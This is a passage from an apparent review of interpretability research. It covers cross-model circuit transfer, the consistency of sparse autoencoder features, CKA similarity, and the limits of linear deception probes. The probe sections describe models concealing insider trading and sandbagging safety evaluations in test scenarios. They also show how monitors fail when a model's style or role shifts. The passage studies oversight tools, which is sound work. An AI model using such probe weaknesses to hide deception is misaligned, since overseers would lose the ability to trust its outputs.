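### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

A newer approach is to learn which components of one model correspond to which components of another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict circuits in large models from small models of the same family, because finding them directly takes a lot of compute and often works badly.

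They first score every attention head and MLP in the small model for its importance to a task. For Llama-3 1B this gives a list s of 528 numbers. They multiply s by a matrix W to get a predicted score for each of the 700 components of Llama-3 3B, and squash each prediction into a number m between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep). They then run the large model with every component's activation set to a blend of its values on a normal prompt and a corrupted one:

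blended activation = m × normal + (1 − m) × corrupted

If the prediction is good, the output stays close to the unmodified model's even when most values of m are small. Training adjusts W to minimise the difference between the two output distributions, plus a penalty on the average m. Without the penalty, training could minimise the difference by keeping everything.

The important test of W uses a task left out of its training. Shao and colleagues trained W on five tasks, applied it to the small model's scores for a sixth, and ranked the large model's components by the result. They measured faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, from a few components to the whole model, and averaged the results. A circuit as good as the full model at every size would score 1, and a random W scored about 0.25. The next table compares the averages over all the tasks with the result of scoring the large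 model's components directly, using the same attribution method.

| Small model → large model | Direct scoring of the large model | Prediction for an unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The prediction beats direct scoring only for Llama-3 3B, where direct scoring works poorly. On that model, direct scoring got between 0.25 and 0.28 on IOI, addition and subtraction, about the same as chance. Shao and colleagues suggest that the small model gives a cleaner signal because attribution works better on small models. In the Qwen pairs, where direct scoring works well, the predictions are barely better than random.

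Their summary figures overstate the weaker results because they divide the prediction's score by the direct score without first subtracting the chance level from each. On a multiple-choice task, the best prediction for Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored 0.30 and direct scoring gave 1.07, which they report as 28 per cent recovery. Subtracting the chance level of 0.25 from both leaves 0.05 out of 0.82, or 6 per cent.

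Three controls tested whether W had learned a real correspondence: shuffling the small model's scores, shuffling the columns of W, and replacing W with a fixed rule that matches layers by relative depth. For Llama-3 3B, all three did worse than the trained W. The depth rule's result means that a component's relative depth was not enough to find its counterpart.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the map only learned which components of the large model matter for nearly every task. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily when the units are whole heads and MLPs, so such a map could do fairly well on a sixth task without matching anything specific to it. Shuffling the inputs would break this map too. A better control would be to ignore the small model and predict the same components for every task.

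A bad prediction is also weak evidence that two models work differently. Merullo and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit for IOI. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained W on IOI for this pair, the predicted circuit scored 0.22, against 1.42 for direct scoring. Either the circuits are less similar than Merullo and colleagues thought, or W does not capture a correspondence that exists. Using a more flexible, nonlinear map did not fix the problem. It raised the average for Llama-3 3B from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks used to train the map, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks.

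All the pairs come from within one family, and Shao and colleagues still have to run the large model many times to train W. They save compute later if the same W works for many further tasks.

### Learning one set of features for two models

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*. They describe both models with a single new list of features, rather than matching existing components, and then compare which of these features each model needs. They worked with pairs of large vision models that name the object in an image.

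Thasarathan and colleagues extend the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features that apply to two models. A cross-layer transcoder uses sparse features to predict the outputs of the MLPs in several successive layers, rather than to rebuild the activations at one point, so the features can link the layers into a circuit. They train the features to be sparse and to preserve each model's output. For a class such as "rabbit", they then remove each model's unnecessary features, which leaves one circuit per model, and take the features that the two circuits share.

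The common part was usually a few hundred features per pair of models, and it kept 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because the transferred features had to work in a model that had not previously used them for that class.

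The percentage compares the common part with the full circuit, not the original model. If a circuit kept 90 per cent of a model's accuracy, and the common part kept 90 per cent of the circuit's, the common part would keep 81 per cent of the model's. Accuracy is also a more lenient measure than the logit difference.

The method is less successful at showing that the circuits are identical. For each pair of models, hundreds of the shared features appeared in only one model's circuit, which Thasarathan and colleagues attribute to the models weighting the same concepts differently. The method may also hide differences, because its training encourages features that describe both models at once. Training it on two models that are known to solve a task differently would show how much it hides. The percentages also can't be applied to language models, because classifying images is a different problem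 from producing text.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

To check whether two models use the same algorithm, researchers normally interpret both and compare the interpretations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to check this without working out what the algorithm is. If this worked reliably, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to any large one found to use the same algorithm.

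The test is based on the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if the same networks implement them. One network can be turned into many that implement the same algorithm by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. To compare models A and B, the test makes altered variants of each and runs them all on the same prompts. It then checks whether the activations of one variant of A are closer to those of another variant of A than to those of a variant of B. "Closer" means that a linear formula can better predict one set of activations from the other, in both directions. The test makes the same check starting from B, and repeats both checks many times with new variants.

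If A and B use the same algorithm, it shouldn't matter which model a variant came from, so each check should succeed about half the time. If they use different algorithms, variants of A should nearly always be closer to each other. Sun and Toneva call their score congruity:

congruity = 1 − |p(A) + p(B) − 1|

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of checks in which a variant was closer to its own model. Congruity is 1 when both are 0.5 and 0 when both are 1. Values of 0.7 and 0.6 would give 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

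Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

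Sun and Toneva then applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuit studies, in which Merullo and colleagues found a common IOI circuit in the two smaller GPT-2 models, and Tigges and colleagues found a different one across Pythia. Two cross-family pairs were exceptions, with higher congruity: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that similar name mover heads might be responsible.

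The agreement is not fully independent, because they used the circuits from those same studies to decide which components they could safely alter. The more serious problem is that, in this test, the models that share an algorithm are also the ones from the same family. Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, so their activations might be similar whatever algorithm they use for IOI. Separating the two effects would require two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one. The hand-written networks come closer to this because they use the same algorithm in different architectures, but they are far simpler than a language model.

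Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its circuit for naming parts of speech and got a score of 0.48, slightly above the average score between sorting algorithms. Without a known reference for each setting, 0.48 could mean that the two partly share an algorithm, or only that both sets of activations came from the same model.

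Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on how far similar activations can support a conclusion about algorithms. In simplified form, with d for the distance between two interpretations and r for the distance between the models' activations:

d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + error terms

Each κ is the distance between the two most dissimilar networks that fit an interpretation. Many very different networks fit "Outputs the name that occurs once", so κ is large, and the interpretations could be far apart even if r were zero. A detailed interpretation that few networks fit has a small κ, so similar activations are much stronger evidence that the interpretations are similar. Under the paper's assumptions, a second bound implies that the interpretations differ if the activations differ enough, unless small changes to a circuit can cause large changes in its activations.

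The alterations a researcher chooses determine the level of detail at which the test compares interpretations. Altering only unimportant heads tests something different from also rewriting how the important heads work. Passing the test doesn't reveal the algorithm, so someone still has to interpret one of the models correctly.

### What transfers

Findings about what components do have generalised best across models, at least for simple operations. Previous-token and induction heads appear in every transformer family where these studies looked for them, and Mamba has a close equivalent of the induction circuit. Findings about when components form during training have also generalised well, although the evidence comes from few model families because most developers don't publish early training checkpoints.

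The layers in which circuits sit have mostly not transferred between models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which is similar in size, and grouped a dozen tasks by the similarity of their circuits. The groups were nearly the same in both models, except that a task about people's professions was grouped with the gendered-pronoun tasks in GPT-2 Small but stood alone in Pythia. However, the heads used for every task were in the early layers of GPT-2 Small and in the middle to late layers of Pythia. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found a similar difference in models that write code, with information about a program's structure in the early layers of DeepSeek and the late layers of Qwen. A monitor built to read a particular layer in one model of either pair would read the wrong layer in the other.

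The way components work together has transferred within some model families but usually not between them. The IOI algorithm holds across sizes of Pythia, and the number-comparison circuit holds across Qwen models, but other families do the same tasks differently. The vision results are a partial exception, since a common set of features accounted for most of the computation in both models of a pair. Few circuit studies have compared geometry in the weights, so there is little evidence on Trott's fifth axis.

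Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery has been done on models with up to about 8 billion parameters, with a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla as a rare exception. Researchers studying a larger model from another family could use a published circuit mainly as a list of operations to look for, and would have to check that each one still has the same effect on the answer.

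## Do different models learn the same features?

Two models can use different circuits for a task and still represent many of the same concepts. If GPT-2 and Pythia both have a feature for "a name that has already appeared", researchers could find it in one model and look for it in the other, even if the two models use it differently.

Researchers usually find features with SAEs, so it is easy to confuse whether two models represent the same concepts with whether two SAE runs on a single model return the same list of features. If the list changes between runs on one model, a difference between two models' lists may come from the SAEs rather than the models. It therefore makes sense to start with the variation within one model.

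### Two SAEs on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if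 it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. Overlap fell when the SAE had more features or used more of them at once, and rose with longer training. Comparing SAEs from more seeds increased the share of features found in at least one other SAE, but only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

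The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the SAE with the second seed would probably have missed the citation feature.

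Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Measuring and improving consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can measure consistency between runs and choose SAEs that have more of it. They pair the decoder vectors with the Hungarian algorithm and average the results:

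consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of features, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two vectors in pair i. If three pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the consistency is 0.7, whereas the fraction of pairs with a similarity above 0.7 is two-thirds.

The most consistent type was the TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. The higher figures are not just a product of averaging, since 83 per cent of the pairs in the Pythia SAEs had a similarity above 0.58. These SAEs were also half the size of those that Paulo and Belrose compared on this model, and the best setting allowed only 20 active features at a time. Based on Paulo and Belrose's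 results, smaller SAEs with fewer active features should overlap more.

Paired features with similar vectors tended to have similar descriptions. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions agreed, the pairs with the most similar vectors averaged 8.3 out of 10 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7. Rarely active features were less consistent. Those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active, so a feature for a rare kind of harmful behaviour could easily be among the least reproducible.

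The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs, trained with the penalty on total feature strength, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same on GPT-2. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds. For each feature in one reference SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this share was 95 per cent or more and unstable if it was 5 per cent or less.

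| Study and model | Measure | TopK | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Average similarity of pairs | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Average similarity of pairs | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Share of stable features | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Dead features, which almost never activate, may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many dead features on Pythia, which lowered the average because they rarely matched anything. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that brings dead features back into use. A more consistent SAE isn't necessarily better. On GPT-2, the standard SAE was more consistent than the TopK SAE but accounted for less of the variance in the activations (83 per cent compared with 89 per cent).

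### What the unstable features are

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 10 per cent of the features were unstable. Removing them did little harm. Removing a set of stable features worsened the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which compensates for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

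Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Similarly, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, and either pair of directions covers the whole map. To test whether this could produce unstable features, the researchers generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

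The real SAEs showed signs of the same thing. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features approximated those of other runs well. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unstable features had an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability has this cause.

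Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs worked better. When the features that recurred most often were used to build a new SAE, nearly all of its features were stable, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

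Comparing neurons avoids the problem of SAE seeds, because neurons are part of the model itself. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer and subtracted the highest correlation from this second search. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

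In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2 per cent. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to medical text, and one to any token that followed a comma. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' weights and found a few recurring roles, such as raising or lowering the model's confidence in the next token, or turning an attention head off.

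The models in each comparison differed only in their random seeds, so neurons are unlikely to match better between models that differ in size or design. But models can share many concepts even when few of their neurons match. If one model represented medical text with a single neuron and another with a combination of 50, for example, both would have the concept but no pair of neurons would match.

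Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero in five GPT-2 Small models trained from different random seeds. About 5 per cent of the neurons were universal, and removing them changed the models' predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. The paper reports that removing "all" the non-universal neurons had very little effect. That is hard to believe, since it would mean about 95 per cent of the MLP neurons are nearly useless. The paper also calls the non-universal neurons a control group. If that group was only a sample of them, the result would be more plausible but much less striking.

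Lan and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features instead of neurons, because a single neuron can respond to several concepts. According to Nandan and colleagues' summary, they found significant alignment between the features of different language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues reached a similar result when they compared Mamba with a transformer. Both results concern similarity between sets of features, so they do not show whether a researcher can take a particular feature from one model and use it in another.

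### Carrying features between models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to do this with a learned linear map. They ran the same text through a small model A and a larger model B, and trained a matrix P and a vector b to predict B's activations at one layer from A's:

h(B) ≈ h(A)P + b

They trained a second map in the opposite direction at the same time, and penalised any change in the activations after a round trip through both maps. The training didn't use probes or steering vectors, so if these still work after passing through the map, the two models must represent the relevant information in similar ways.

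The researchers first tested the maps by building hybrids, in which text passes through the early layers of one model, then the map, then the late layers of the other. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Small model A → larger model B | A alone | B alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small → GPT-2 Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
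| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids as close to the original models, which is fair only for GPT-2, where the hybrid is about as good as the small model. The other two hybrids are clearly worse than the small model alone, so the map must lose or distort information that the larger model needs.

Some individual directions transferred well. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained directly on the larger model. A whole SAE transferred less well. When Chen and colleagues transferred one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of variance it failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the transferred features can only occupy as many dimensions as the smaller model has. In the Pythia pair, starting from the transferred SAE still cut the computation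 needed to train a good SAE for the larger model by 30 to 50 per cent.

Steering vectors that make one Gemma model answer in a particular language gave mixed results when transferred to the other. For some languages, the transferred vector worked nearly as well as one computed in the target model, but for others it hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

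To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They classed features that stayed active across the rewrites as structural (such as one for the last comma in a list) and the rest as semantic (such as one for food). In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A researcher looking for a feature for a concept such as deception therefore can't assume it will transfer well.

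The two models in each of the three pairs belong to the same family and use the same tokens. Chen and colleagues trained the maps on general internet text, and they leave transfer between families and transfer to chat-formatted text for future work.

### The convergence hypothesis and CKA

If models become more alike as they improve, interpretability findings should transfer between them more easily. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs, training objectives and data develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, because they are modelling the same reality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, point out that most of the evidence consists of similarity scores averaged over whole datasets.

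A common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares models without matching their features. In effect, it makes a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and then measures how well the two tables agree. The linear version is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X contains one model's activations for one input, minus their average over all inputs, and Y contains the other model's activations for the same inputs. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

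Suppose three models have only one activation each, and we run them on four prompts, two about cats and then two about cars. Model A's activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and model B's are (3, 3, −3, −3). Their CKA is 12² / (4 × 36) = 1, because both models separate cats from cars. Model C's activations are (1, −1, 1, −1), perhaps because it separates questions from statements, and its CKA with A is 0. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score. This lets CKA compare models of different widths, but it also means a high score doesn't identify any feature that the models share.

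### Similarity before and after the answer

Usama and Chang tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model wrote anything. They divided each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They treat this layer as the point where the model's answer is determined.

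Across 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should transfer between architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

The CKA score of 0.875 is by itself weak evidence that the models share circuits, because networks that have learned no circuits can score almost as high. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained models. Induction heads do recur in many models, but we know this because researchers looked for them directly.

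The low score of 0.274 is hard to interpret too, because the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and doesn't reconcile the two. The dividing point is also questionable, because a probe could predict success just by detecting that a problem is easy, long before the model has computed an answer.

Even a reliable score of 0.274 would not show that late circuits differ, because CKA gives the most weight to the activations that vary most. Suppose a layer has 100 independent activations with equal variance. If we multiply one of them by 100 and divide the weights that later components use to read it by 100, the network's outputs stay the same (ignoring the normalisation steps in a real transformer), but CKA between the original and altered layers is only about 0.1.

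Usama and Chang have better evidence that models can have similar representations without reasoning well. CKA was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

### Attention designs

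Usama and Chang also claim that findings about individual attention heads may not transfer between two designs of attention. In multi-head attention, every head computes its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to select tokens and copy information from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, which saves memory. The researchers set one head's output to zero at a time and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Zeroing the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of the answers in the four models they class as multi-head, compared with 20 per cent in the two they class as grouped-query.

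This is a small comparison, and the models differ in much besides attention. The classification may also be wrong, because the paper lists both of its Qwen-2.5 models as multi-head, while Qwen's developers say that series uses grouped-query attention. If they are right, the model with the 63 per cent head belongs in the other group and the pattern disappears. Usama and Chang acknowledge that removing a whole head disrupts the model broadly, so the percentages measure how important a head is in general, not what it does. Heads in the two designs could differ in importance and still do the same jobs.

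### Geometry and causal role

A feature's effect depends on the later components that use it, and a comparison of activations leaves those components out. Suppose two models have identical activations at some layer, including one direction for "this name has appeared before" and another for "this noun is plural". The first model's later layers use the repeated-name direction to choose an answer, while the second model's later layers use only the plural direction. CKA between the two layers is 1, and a probe for repeated names works equally well in both, but ablating the repeated-name direction changes only the first model's answers.

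Usama and Chang tried to demonstrate such a gap in real models. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models, where it was right 66 per cent of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a version of the test with more problems. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. The first part is shaky, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. The second is less surprising than it sounds, because a signal that a problem is hard could predict failure without containing anything the model needs to solve it.

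Chen and colleagues found a clearer case. They identified a feature in GPT-2 Small that turns an attention head off by making it attend to the first token, which usually holds nothing useful to copy. When they transferred the feature to GPT-2 Medium, it turned off a head there too, but it also had the opposite effect in the larger model, turning attention on. They found this second effect only because they ablated the feature's contribution to individual heads and watched how their attention changed. A similarity score between the feature's directions in the two models would have shown the match but not the extra effect.

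The same check applies to any feature reused for security. If a developer maps a deception direction from one model into another and the direction is active on the same texts in both, it may be good enough for monitoring text of that kind. But only an intervention in the new model can show that the model uses the direction when it deceives.

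## Do probes, features and steering vectors work on new kinds of data?

A developer who works with only one model doesn't have to match features between models, but the inputs can still change. Researchers might build a deception probe on short factual statements and then need it to monitor a model that gives financial advice or writes fiction.

### How a probe learns the wrong thing

To train a linear probe, researchers collect examples with and without a property, such as deceptive and honest answers. They record the activations h at one layer, often averaged over the tokens of the answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

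score = w · h + b

Logistic regression turns this score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Training uses only the labels and the activations, so the probe can pick up any difference between the two groups of examples, including style, topic or the wording of an instruction.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the probe gets the order wrong more often than right.

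Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 when the model is being deceptive and 0 when it isn't. The second is 3 when the text is dramatic and 0 when it is plain. In the training data, every lie is dramatic and every true answer is plain. Many choices of w would separate the lies from the true answers, but the penalty favours weights in the ratio 1 to 3 because they produce the largest gap in scores for their size. The table uses w = (1, 3) and b = 0.

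| Example | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic lie (in training) | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Plain truth (in training) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Plain lie (new) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Dramatic truth (new) | (0, 3) | 9 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the training data and 0 on the two new kinds of example. On an equal mixture of all four kinds, a lie outscores a truth in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The probe could therefore look like a weak deception detector, although it relies mainly on style. Testing on held-out examples from the original dataset would not reveal the problem, because style and deception coincide there too. Training on all four kinds would fix it, since style would no longer predict the label.

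### Apollo's probes and their successors

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed their 2025 deception probes to avoid some of these side effects. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct one system prompt (the instructions that set a chatbot's role) telling it to be honest and another telling it to be deceptive. After each prompt, they inserted the same true statement as the model's answer but left out its ending, so that "The blue whale is the…" could still become true or false. The probe can't rely on the answer's wording, which is identical, but it can rely on anything else the instruction changes in the activations. For example, an instruction to deceive might also prepare the model to play a character.

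The probes generalised well from these simple facts to much more complicated scenarios. They scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). But they sometimes flagged honest answers, and Parrack and colleagues later found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which choices in training a probe affect its performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the facts. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions accounted for 71.0 per cent. These shares depend on how widely the researchers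 varied each factor, and they wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers.

Apollo's original instructions produced a probe that averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Natarajan and colleagues used a small validation sample to choose the best single replacement for those instructions, which raised the average to 0.721. They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of the resulting probes separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

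The larger gain is partly luck, because the researchers chose the best of 16 probes for each dataset using the test results themselves. To check this, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated new test sets for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for its own type in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat Apollo's original instructions in 12. Matching a probe to a type of deception therefore helps, but not with every type. Several of the probes are also near-duplicates.

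The largest improvement was on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. With the original instructions, the probe scored only 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the system prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. A probe for pressured lying scored 0.697, which is still far too low to rely on.

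### New styles and new kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the instructions matters so much more than changing the facts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence for a simpler explanation, that probes detect the instruction to lie. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. In 29 to 41 per cent of the examples with an instruction to lie, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes detected these almost perfectly too. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 for these correct answers and 1.000 for successful lies. The probe might be detecting an intention that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar thinks the instruction itself is a better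 explanation.

Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including as a pirate, as a robot and sarcastically. The probes had scored at least 0.998 on ordinary answers, but across the styles they averaged 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes more of the surface features that the probes had learned.

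In a second experiment, he added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen styles.

| Model | Ordinary training, first experiment | Ordinary training, second experiment | Training on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

In the largest model, a bad choice of layer seems to explain more of the collapse than narrow training data, which Kumar concludes was the cause. Most of the improvement came before Kumar added any new styles. The second experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at that layer a probe with ordinary training already scored 0.921. Training on varied styles raised the score by another 0.062.

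The probes did much worse when the kind of deception changed. Kumar compared false answers the model was instructed to give, lies it told while playing a role, and MASK answers that contradict what it appears to believe. The next table shows the results for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
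| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that, if the probe's scores were reversed, it would rank a lie above an honest answer 85 per cent of the time. The direction from instructed lies carries information about MASK, but it points the wrong way, as Natarajan and colleagues also found with Apollo's instructions. Such a probe could be worse for monitoring than no probe, because it would direct attention towards the honest answers.

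Kumar checked whether the choice of layer was responsible here too, by retraining each probe at the best layer for the test data. The average across the pairs fell from 0.602 to 0.574. But 0.602 should be the average of the six transfer scores in the table, which is 0.42, so this check is hard to interpret. He also tested whether the probes only detect uncertainty about the next word. Removing this signal lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

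### Deception in the context and in the answer

Test sets differ in where the deception occurs, which can determine whether a probe appears to generalise. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using pairs like Apollo's. Three had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, but the best of the five scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined.

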